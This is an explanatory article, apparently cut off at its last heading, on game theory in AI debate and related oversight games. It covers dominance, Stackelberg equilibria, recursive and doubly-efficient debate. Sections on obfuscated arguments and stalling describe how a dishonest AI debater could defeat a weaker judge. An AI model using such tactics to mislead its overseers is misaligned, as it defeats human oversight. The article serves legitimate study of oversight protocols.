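# Dominant-strategy and Stackelberg equilibria in AI debate and related oversight games

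## Oversight games, best responses and commitment

In an oversight game, designers choose the rules and rewards so that the AI systems playing it give correct answers to a weaker judge, which may be a person or a less capable AI model. In AI debate, the best-known game of this kind, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The designers hope that telling the truth is the best way to win.

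Whether honest play is best depends on what "best" means, since the opponent also affects the outcome. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, honest play is best whatever the opponent does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, honest play is best for a player who commits to a strategy first and then faces an opponent that responds optimally. Researchers have proved different guarantees of this kind for different debate protocols, which are the rules by which two AI debaters exchange messages and a judge assigns the reward.

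### Why reward AI systems through a game

Ordinary training on human feedback works when a person can recognise good behaviour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start with tasks that people can demonstrate, such as classifying an image, and move on to tasks that people cannot perform but can still judge, such as a robot's backflip. They then consider questions where a flaw in the answer is too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply. In debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a point the judge can settle.

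Scalable oversight is the problem of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026). Direct checking can be too expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but nobody can afford to have experts read a whole contract to produce one training label. Other faults are hard to see because they lie in how the work was done. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that carries out a social-science project, computes hundreds of statistics on subgroups and then analyses the most surprising one. The instructions did not forbid this,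 and even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge.

A software example shows how a debate could shrink such a task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks one step, a library call, and disputes what the library does. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

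In the original proposal, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. In their own small experiment, two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that received no other input. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

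Evidence from language is more mixed. Some experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports gains for human judges in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. When weaker language models judged, the effect ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate was the most successful at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in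 all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

The theory models the human judge as a human judgement oracle, a black box that takes one small question and returns a reliable answer. Every theorem about equilibria in debate therefore describes the debaters' incentives on the assumption that the judge answers the last small question correctly.

### What honest play means in each role

The meaning of "honest" depends on what a player can choose. A debater that picks its own answer plays honestly by giving the true one and defending it with true statements, and the reward can affect which answer it picks. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday and the judge can rank any two destinations. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Irving and colleagues point out that in a two-round debate, Alice can win only by opening with the best destination, because Bob will otherwise name a better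 one. Longer debates bring in hidden facts. For example, Alice objects that a passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

Sometimes the experimenter assigns the sides, as with the consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time, or the prover in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a network rewarded for getting a verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth. It makes little sense to ask whether honesty is a best response for a player who has to argue for a falsehood. The designer instead wants a player to be able to win if and only if it has the true side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate this way in their 2023 paper. Their protocol prescribes an honest strategy for the "yes" debater when the answer is yes, and for the "no" debater otherwise.

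A player who only criticises or estimates gives no answer of its own. An honest critic objects to flaws that it believes are there. In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob attaches probabilities to them. Bob may be unable to work out which subclaims are true, so for him honesty means aiming for probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth on average. Bob needs even less knowledge in the protocol of Li and colleagues, where he can play his part without knowing where the error lies. He checks whether Alice's argument would collapse if a few subclaims were wrong, and otherwise draws one subclaim at random for further debate, using probabilities computed from the structure of the argument.

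In every role, honesty concerns only the claim under assessment. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that a debate may establish the right proposition while a debater steers how the judge interprets the evidence or influences the judge's later decisions. An equilibrium in which honesty is rewarded does not prevent this.

### Best responses and dominance

Write *a* for Alice's strategy, *b* for Bob's, u₁(a, b) for Alice's payoff and u₂(a, b) for Bob's. A strategy is a complete plan; for a debater, it fixes what to say after every possible exchange so far. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means drawing among plans at random with chosen probabilities, and then the payoff is the average over the draws. In the standard definition, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give, *a* is a best response to *b* if

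u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every strategy a′ of Alice's.

This takes *b* as given, and a player usually does not know what the other will do. Dominance removes the need to know. Strategy *a* strictly dominates a′ if

u₁(a, b) > u₁(a′, b) for every b,

and weakly dominates it if the same holds with ≥ for every *b* and with > for at least one. A dominant strategy dominates all the player's other strategies, so it is a best response to everything the opponent might do.

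*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed the second-price auction, the classic case of truth-telling as a dominant strategy. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 100. If the best rival bid is 80, an honest bid of 100 wins the painting for 80, a gain of 20. A bid of 90 would gain the same, and a bid of 70 would lose the painting. If the best rival bid is 120, an honest bid gains nothing, but to win, the bidder would have to bid above 120 and pay 120, a loss of 20. Since a winner's own bid never sets the price, the only possible effect of bidding below or above the true value is to miss a profitable purchase or make an unprofitable one. Honesty is only weakly dominant, because other bids often do just as well, but the bidder can choose it without considering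 the rivals. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the best bid against a rival's 80 is slightly above 80, so the bidder has to guess what the rivals will bid.

In a very small oversight game, Alice can be honest or lie, and Bob can check her answer or accept it. The entries are Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are their negatives because the game is zero-sum.

| | Bob checks | Bob accepts |
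|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 1 | 1 |
| **Lie** | 0 | v |

Suppose an unchecked lie earns Alice v = 1, the same as the truth. Honesty then earns her as much as lying if Bob accepts and more if he checks. Honesty is therefore weakly dominant, so Alice doesn't need to predict what Bob will do.

Raise v to 2, so that a lie which gets through pays more than the truth, and dominance is gone, because against a Bob who accepts, Alice does better by lying. Honesty does keep one attractive property. It earns 1 against every Bob, while lying may earn 0. A payoff that a strategy secures against every opponent is a security guarantee: *a* guarantees the amount g if u₁(a, b) ≥ g for every *b*. The largest amount that Alice can guarantee is

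max over a of min over b of u₁(a, b),

and game theorists call a strategy that reaches it a maximin strategy. If Alice mixes, being honest with probability p, a Bob who checks holds her to p, so she guarantees most with p = 1. Honesty is her maximin strategy even though it is no longer dominant.

A typical debate theorem states that an honest debater wins against every opponent. This is a security guarantee, which is easy to confuse with dominance. The honest strategy is dominant only if no other strategy could earn more against any of them. If the payoff is the probability of winning, a strategy that wins for certain against everyone is a best response to everyone, since no payoff exceeds 1. If it wins with probability at least 1 − ε, switching to another strategy gains at most ε. But if it guarantees only a two-thirds chance of winning, a trick may do better against a weak opponent. In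 the small game with v = 2, an unchecked lie has a higher payoff than a safe win, so the strategy that guarantees the safe win is not dominant.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A game in which neither player has a dominant strategy can still have a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies, *a* and *b*, that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues first expressed their hope for debate in these terms, hoping that both agents try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

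In the small game with v = 2, suppose Bob checks with probability q. Alice earns 1 by being honest and 2(1 − q) by lying, so honesty is a best response only if 2(1 − q) ≤ 1, which means Bob checks at least half the time. Every pair in which Alice is honest and q is at least ½ is a Nash equilibrium. There are no others, because if Alice lies with any positive probability, Bob does strictly better by always checking, and then she does better by being honest. But when Alice is honest, Bob's payoff is −1 whether he checks or accepts, so he has no incentive to keep q at ½ or above. If q falls below ½, Alice's best response is to lie.

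A Stackelberg equilibrium deals with this by letting one player, the leader, commit to a whole strategy first. The follower sees the commitment and best-responds, and the leader chooses her strategy with that response in mind. She cannot back out once she has committed. If she commits to a mixed strategy, the follower learns the probabilities but does not see the result of the draw.

Suppose Alice leads in the game with v = 2. If she commits to lying, Bob checks and she earns 0. If she commits to honesty, she earns 1 whatever he does. Any mixture earns her less than 1, so honesty is her only optimal commitment. No condition on q is needed, because Bob now responds to lying by checking, which removes the incentive she had to lie in the Nash case. The argument requires Bob to see her strategy and respond well. If he accepts everything instead, lying earns her 2 again.

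Training finds approximate solutions at best, so theorems about debate use an approximate version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2026 work on prover-estimator debate, allow each player to fall short of the optimum by up to α. Write β(a) for the follower's response to the leader's strategy *a*. A leader's strategy â together with the response rule β is an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium if

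u₂(a, β(a)) ≥ u₂(a, b) − α for every a and every b, and

u₁(â, β(â)) ≥ u₁(a, β(a)) − α for every a.

The first line covers every strategy the leader could choose, including those she rejects, because she rejects them based on how the follower would respond. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition.

The slack α leaves room for some lying. Take v = 2 and α = 0.1, and let Alice lie with probability ε. If Bob always checks, she earns 1 − ε, compared with 1 if she is always honest, so she can lie up to a tenth of the time and still satisfy the second line. Bob's own slack lets him be careless enough to give her another 0.1, which raises the limit to a fifth. An approximate equilibrium theorem is therefore informative about honesty only if α is small compared with the payoff a liar loses by lying.

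Dominance and Stackelberg optimality can even come apart completely once the game is not zero-sum. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up strictly dominates Down. Without commitment, the row player chooses Up, the column player answers Left, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player prefers Right, and the row player gets 2. Committing to Down with probability 0.51 is better still, because Right remains the better reply and the row player averages 2.49. The row player, as leader, therefore does best by mostly playing a dominated strategy. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where the follower chooses the reply that is worst for the leader. A dominant strategy earns at least as much as any other against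 each reply, so it also earns at least as much in the worst case.

### When the order of commitment matters

For zero-sum games there is a famous result about who goes first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if each player has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them freely, then

max over a of min over b of u₁(a, b) = min over b of max over a of u₁(a, b).

On the left, Alice commits and Bob replies, and the right reverses the order. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 1 in the small game with v = 2. Conitzer notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the optimal mixed strategies to commit to are therefore the same as the maximin strategies and the Nash equilibrium strategies.

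The distinction between Nash and Stackelberg equilibria can still matter for debate, which is usually zero-sum, partly because equilibria with the same value can involve different behaviour. Suppose Bob leads in the small game and commits to checking exactly half the time. Alice then earns 1 whether she is honest or lies, and Bob's commitment is optimal because no other would hold her below 1. Lying is a best response to it, so there is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Bob leading in which Alice always lies. There is no such equilibrium when Alice leads.

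The theorem also requires that players can mix strategies freely. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both players must commit to a definite side, whoever goes first loses, so the left-hand quantity is −1 and the right-hand quantity is 1. If they can mix by tossing a fair coin, both quantities are 0. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) studies the intermediate cases, where a player may mix only a limited number of pure strategies, and the equality fails there too. Theorems about AI debate often bound each player's computing power, and the strategies available within that bound may not include the mixtures that von Neumann's result relies on.

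### One strategy for all opponents, or a reply to each

Matching pennies with definite sides also shows the difference in logic behind all of this. For every side that Bob might show, Alice has a side that beats it. No single side of hers beats both of his. In symbols, with "good" standing for whatever result the designer wants:

- there is an a such that for every b, a does well against b (∃a ∀b);
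- for every b, there is an a that does well against b (∀b ∃a).

If one strategy is good against every opponent, then there is a good reply to each opponent. The converse fails, because the good reply may differ from one opponent to the next. Dominance and security guarantees both require a single strategy that is good against all opponents. The follower in a Stackelberg equilibrium needs only a good reply to the strategy the leader has chosen.

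The order of play in a Stackelberg game refers to when the players choose their strategies, not when they speak. In any debate, Bob hears what Alice has said before he answers, and a single fixed strategy for Bob already includes an answer to everything she might say. As a Stackelberg follower, he can also choose that strategy to suit hers, which is the rule by which she produces her statements.

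The two standard guarantees for a debate protocol have this structure. Completeness is the guarantee that a player arguing honestly for a true claim can succeed, and soundness is the guarantee that a false claim can be defeated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, fix an honest strategy A for the debater who argues "yes" and an honest strategy B for the one who argues "no". They also fix two thresholds, c above ½ and s below it:

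- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, then for every opposing strategy B′, the judge accepts the claim with probability at least c when A plays B′.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, then for every opposing strategy A′, the judge accepts it with probability at most s when A′ plays B.

Both lines specify the honest strategy before the opponent's. The opponents A′ and B′ may use unlimited computing time, while A and B must run within a stated limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this as a formal version of the wish that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

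A weaker form of soundness requires only that, for every dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has some strategy that defeats it. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only this weaker form of soundness, but its completeness guarantee is stronger because a single honest strategy for Alice succeeds against every strategy of Bob's. Li and colleagues prove that each debater in their newer protocol has a single honest strategy that succeeds against every opposing strategy, so they describe honesty as dominant for both.

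Games with one prover and a verifier follow a related pattern. Anil and colleagues call a verifier complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Both definitions hold the verifier's strategy fixed, so the verifier in effect commits first.

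## Recursive debate: when the honest debater cannot find the flaw

The 2018 debate proposal included a theorem that a judge with modest computing power can decide very hard questions by watching two debaters who play optimally, because the debater with the true answer has a strategy that beats every opponent. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can sometimes build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and the honest strategy no longer wins.

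### How debate extends the judge's reach

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI system can give the judge evidence x, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) = 1?", where q is the question. These make up the class NP. Timetabling is an example, since it is easy to check that a timetable satisfies every constraint, even if the timetable was hard to find.

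Now let a second system object. Alice offers x, Bob answers with y, and Alice wins if H(q, x, y) = 1. She can force a win if there is an x that works for every y. Each further statement adds a quantifier, so a long debate corresponds to the formula

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this can express every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in a board game with a fixed limit on the number of turns. This proves the theorem that, for every PSPACE problem, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer.

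Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must divide her count between the two halves of the range. She says 15 for the numbers up to 50, which is right, and 11 for 51 to 100, where there are 10. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice now has to divide her 11 between 51–75 and 76–100, and at least one of the new counts must be wrong. After about seven halvings a single number is left, say 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks it, finds that 91 = 7 × 13, and declares Bob the winner. For the primes up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes about n halvings. Debates like this are recursive because each round applies the same procedure to one part of the disputed claim.

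### Why an unlimited honest debater wins

If there are finitely many possible statements and a limit on the number of turns, all possible debates form a finite tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete debate, and the judge's verdict marks the leaf as a win for Alice or for Bob. A player with unlimited computing power can extend these marks upwards:

1. Where Alice speaks next, mark the point "Alice" if at least one of her statements leads to a point marked "Alice", and "Bob" otherwise.
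2. Where Bob speaks next, mark the point "Bob" if at least one of his statements leads to a point marked "Bob", and "Alice" otherwise.
3. Repeat this level by level until the root has a mark.

If the root is marked "Alice", she can always choose a statement that leads to another point with her mark, and on Bob's turns all his statements lead to points with her mark too. The debate therefore ends at a leaf where she wins. If the root is marked "Bob", he can win in the same way. The marks follow the quantifiers in the formula, so the root is marked "Alice" exactly when the formula is true.

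Each mark guarantees only a good reply to each statement by the opponent, but an unlimited player can combine these replies into one strategy that wins against every opponent. Because the win is certain, Alice has a dominant strategy, which is to give the true answer and defend it with these replies. It is only weakly dominant, since lying also wins if Bob replies badly.

Finding the replies can take an enormous amount of work. With ten possible statements at each of 20 turns, the tree has 10²⁰ leaves. In the prime-counting debate, Bob needs the true counts to know which half to dispute. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes up to 2ⁿ, or about 10¹⁵ steps for n = 100.

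The judge, by contrast, can have very little work to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation. Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. For a computation with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate and three give its output and two inputs. The debaters are again all-powerful.

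Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve every PSPACE problem. They also worry that two debaters might learn to be honest during training, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object more generally that a winning strategy may exist that nobody can find. Their debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In some of their examples, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. For every constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts raise that number to at least a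 constant multiple of d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus some smaller terms.

Even debaters who know the judge's standards perfectly may lack the computing power to find the reply they need.

### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the problem with an example from number theory. Suppose x is the product of two large random primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is composite without finding a factor, so they both know Alice is wrong. But there is no known efficient way to factor such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

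Alice divides the possible factors of x into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to pick one interval and dispute the claim about it. Alice then divides that interval into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each, and the debate continues until the judge can check the remaining numbers directly. The tree is finite, so Bob can in principle win by always picking the interval that contains a factor, but if he could do that reliably, he could factor x.

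A small number shows what happens if he guesses. The number 992,447 is 613 × 1,619. Pretend that nobody can factor it, and let Alice claim that it has no factor from 2 to 1,000. She splits this range into ten intervals of about 100 numbers each, and only her claim about 601–700 is false. If Bob picks that interval, the next false claim is about 611–620, and the last is about 613 itself. At each level, a random choice is right one time in ten, so Bob reaches the factor with probability

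1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

A random search through d levels, with q intervals at each, succeeds with probability 1 in q^d. One wrong choice loses the debate, because everything Alice claims from then on is true. The 2,048-bit numbers common in RSA encryption have a smaller factor of about 300 digits, so ten-way splitting takes about 300 levels and a random search succeeds about once in 10³⁰⁰ debates.

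This nearly removes Alice's incentive to be honest. In the three-level debate, if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, she earns 1 by telling the truth and 0.999 by lying. She could therefore lie every time in an approximate equilibrium with a slack α of 0.001 or more.

Repeating the debate helps little. After 1,000 independent debates, Bob has a 63% chance of having found the factor at least once, and he needs about 3,000 debates to reach 95%. The judge could instead check all 1,000 candidates once and be certain. Choosing questions more cleverly does not help much either. If a claim requires all of its q subclaims to be true, and so on for d levels, Li and colleagues prove that a checker who can test the subclaims only by querying the judge needs at least 0.8 × q^d queries to be right at least 90% of the time. In this example, that is 800 queries. They also note that the PSPACE result requires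 Bob to determine which of Alice's subclaims are flawed, which may be much harder than it was for Alice to produce them.

Showing the judge the result of the Miller–Rabin test might not settle the debate in Bob's favor. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a debate in which the honest player uses this test on RSA-2048, a well-known 2,048-bit composite. The honest player supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest player picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely. The honest player can only answer that one of these claims must be wrong, but the dishonest player can say the same about the two steps of the honest proof. Each player then insists that the other's argument contains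 an error, and neither has located one.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest player could probably convince the judge that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring. They were more worried about arguments from their experiments with people, where the difference was harder to see.

### Obfuscation in debates between people

In these experiments, people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The researchers had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. A structured format forced evasive debaters to state definite claims. Cross-examination made it harder to use an ambiguous word and decide later what it meant. A small penalty for choosing the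 next topic discouraged debaters from repeating the same question.

These changes did not stop what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A debater could defend a wrong answer with a long chain of plausible steps, only a few of which were false, and neither side could tell which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could determine, this was possible for all the physics questions they had studied. In their recipe, the debater starts with an assigned answer, true or not, and looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim to support the answer, then repeats the process for each new claim.

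A version in formal logic makes the mechanism exact. Suppose F is false, and A, B and C are unrelated statements, each with an even chance of being true. Alice argues for F from two claims, A and "A implies F". She supports each of these with two more:

- for A: "B implies A", and "if B implies A, then A";
- for "A implies F": "C implies (A implies F)", and "if C implies (A implies F), then A implies F".

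Exactly one of these four statements is false, and which one depends on whether A, B and C are true. If A is true, both statements in the first line are true, and C determines which statement in the second line is false. Each statement has a one-in-four chance of being false. Another round of splitting gives eight statements with one false, and ten levels give 1,024. Alice needs only a supply of statements that neither debater can settle, not a famous hard problem like factoring.

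Honest arguments from the physics debates could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano show two with around 30 statements each, even though less than half of the tree had been filled in. At the lowest level, the two sides disagreed at most about whether something was almost certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. A critic with no specific objection could still say there was probably an error somewhere.

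This leaves the judge without a good rule for handling alleged flaws that the critic cannot locate. Counting them against an argument lets dishonest critics defeat long honest arguments, while ignoring them lets obfuscated arguments stand. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the result as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, since neither debater can show a flaw in the other's argument.

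There is limited evidence that people cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A specialist may well sense that an argument takes an odd route, but would still have to explain that suspicion to the judge, which is hard if it comes from having solved many similar problems.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only compute in polynomial time, debate can solve only problems in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is similar to NP, except that the checker may also use random numbers. In practice, a debater has to be able to write out the whole argument. Doubly-efficient debate has this requirement, while prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and has Bob assign probabilities to subclaims instead of finding the false one.

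### Is honesty the only equilibrium?

Obfuscated arguments have a flaw that is too hard to find. In the comments on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, discussed another way for honest play to fail, in which the debate never reaches a statement the judge can settle.

Demski assumed that every bad argument has an honest rebuttal, but he also allowed that good arguments may have misleading rebuttals that still convince the judge. So in a zero-sum debate, a player who has run out of honest things to say has no reason to stop, because conceding means certain defeat, while continuing gives roughly even odds of having the last word.

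He therefore proposed a scoring rule that is not zero-sum. A player gains 1 point for a rebuttal that seems decisive and loses 2 if the opponent then rebuts it. A player whose misleading rebuttal is exposed therefore loses 1 point overall and would do better to concede. If the penalty were only 1, the player would lose nothing by trying. Honest play is then an equilibrium, because each player expects the other to expose a lie and to concede to the truth. But Demski expected other equilibria too. A player who fears misleading rebuttals may stay silent, even after a lie.

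Shah replied that ordinary zero-sum debate already rewards honesty if arguments come to an end. Suppose the true answer has a finite tree of supporting claims, and the judge can check the claims at the bottom. The honest player states the answer and the subclaims that support it. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the subclaims, and a dispute moves the debate down one level. If the debate is long enough to reach the bottom, the honest player has the last word and wins, so honesty is the only equilibrium. But if every argument, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones.

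He also found a problem with the penalty of 2. Suppose Alice lies and Bob knows the honest rebuttal, but Alice will find a misleading answer to it with probability r. Bob expects 1 − 2r points from giving the rebuttal and 0 from conceding. If r is above one half, he concedes and her lie goes unchallenged.

A debate of two or three statements is enough to test both positions. Alice gives an answer, Bob may rebut it, and in the longer version Alice may rebut Bob. The judge accepts Alice's answer unless Bob's rebuttal goes unanswered.

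| | Alice's answer is true | Alice's answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Only false statements have rebuttals** | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| **Every statement has a rebuttal, Bob speaks last** | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| **Every statement has a rebuttal, Alice speaks last** | Alice wins | Alice wins |

In the first row, the outcome depends on whether Alice's answer is true, as Shah argued. In the other two, it depends only on who speaks last, so Alice does equally well with a true or a false answer, and either is compatible with equilibrium. Honest play by both debaters is one of several equilibria when Alice speaks last, but it is not an equilibrium when Bob does, because he can beat a true answer only with a misleading rebuttal and would lose by conceding.

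By the end of the exchange, the two largely agreed. Demski accepted that his scoring rule helps only under rather strange assumptions, and that an honest equilibrium requires some arguments to have no misleading rebuttal at all. Rebuttals that are merely hard to find are still a problem, because the players in a true equilibrium already know them. Demski still thought that, because of how debaters learn, the difficulty of finding lies might keep them honest during training.

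Shah's argument requires the opponent to engage with the honest player's argument. Demski imagined a player who claims that 2 + 2 = 5, offers an endless argument for it and says that some unspecified step in the opponent's proof must be wrong. Shah suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would double the work. The debate must also be long enough, and Shah thought that some questions presumably have no checkable argument within a fixed depth. In some examples from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an honest debater has to reveal many separate facts to prove the truth, and if a single debater cannot reveal them all in time, the only optimal play is a wrong answer. A dishonest debater can also stall with misleading points that take a long time to refute.

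Researchers can partly measure whether a debate has settled the question. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If judges are still switching sides in response to the last few statements, the debate has not settled it.

A settled judge may still be wrong, though. The debate about 992,447 always ends after three levels, and the judge can check the last claim with certainty. It satisfies Shah's conditions, and the honest debater would win if both debaters had unlimited computing power. But when Bob guesses, the judge confidently accepts a false answer 999 times in 1,000. Barnes, who joined the discussion with Demski and Shah, said that cross-examination can remove the limit on depth if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, she thought obfuscated arguments would probably prevent debate from supervising anything beyond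 NP.

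## Doubly-efficient debate: an honest strategy that holds against every opponent

In a recursive debate, neither debater writes out the whole argument, so there can be a flaw in a part that nobody has worked through. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, one debater, Alice, writes out the whole argument. The other, Bob, picks out one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited time. Its honest strategy works against every opponent, however powerful.

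### One wrong step is enough

The protocol is for tasks that someone could describe as a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher tells an AI model to search the literature, discard every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run a given statistical analysis. The human judgement oracle decides whether a flaw is clear. A long task could need thousands of such judgements.

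Formally, the instructions are a program M, the question is an input x, and Alice claims that M outputs "yes" on x. The simplest version assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question:

1. Alice writes a transcript with the result of every step, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob names one step and the earlier results that it uses.
3. The judge reads those results, works out the step and compares it with Alice's version. This takes at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the two match, and Bob wins if they don't.

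Alice's transcript must also end in "yes", which the original rules leave implicit. Otherwise she could win with a correct computation that outputs "no".

Suppose the true output is "no". The judge checks each step against the earlier results as Alice wrote them. If every step were right, the transcript would end in "no", so a transcript that ends in "yes" must contain at least one wrong step. Bob finds one by running M himself and stopping at the first line where Alice's transcript differs from his. For instance, to report three flawed studies when there are two, Alice has to misjudge a study or add wrongly. The judge can settle a dispute about a study by asking a person about that one study, and can check the addition without asking anyone.

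Bob can do this because he can carry out every step that Alice can. When a debater consults the oracle in this setup, it is predicting what a person would say, and only the judge's questions go to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that these predictions are accurate, though not that the debaters report them honestly. They acknowledge that assuming accuracy may overestimate what AI models can do.

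### What the definition requires

A protocol consists of two honest strategies, A for "yes" and B for "no", and a judge V. The definition limits the running time of all three and the number of queries V may make to the oracle. It also requires completeness and soundness. If the debater on the true side plays its honest strategy, V accepts a true claim with probability at least c and a false one with probability at most s, whatever the opponent does. The quantifiers are ordered ∃(A, B, V) ∀x ∀opponent, so the same honest strategies must work for every question x and every opponent.

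For the protocol with a consistent oracle, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this with c = 1 and s = 0, so the debater arguing the true side always wins. If M takes T steps and its questions to the oracle have length l, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, slightly more than doing the task itself. The judge needs time proportional to l log T and a constant number of human judgements. Making the computation a thousand times longer adds about ten bits to each address the judge reads.

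### Cross-examination

The judge's small workload depends on cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced. It lets the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, this means running several copies or deleting earlier messages from the model's context. A copy that answers a question about step 500 has no access to what another copy said about step 2, so it cannot adjust its answer to match. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the judge may also read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it.

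The paper also gives a protocol without cross-examination, which works by halving, like the prime-counting debate. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until a single step is left. Here Bob can reliably identify the wrong half, because he can run the computation from the memory contents Alice has stated. But the judge has to read every snapshot of the memory. For a million steps and a million bits of memory, that is about 20 snapshots, or 20 million bits. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the inputs to one step.

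### Dominant for the debater with the true side

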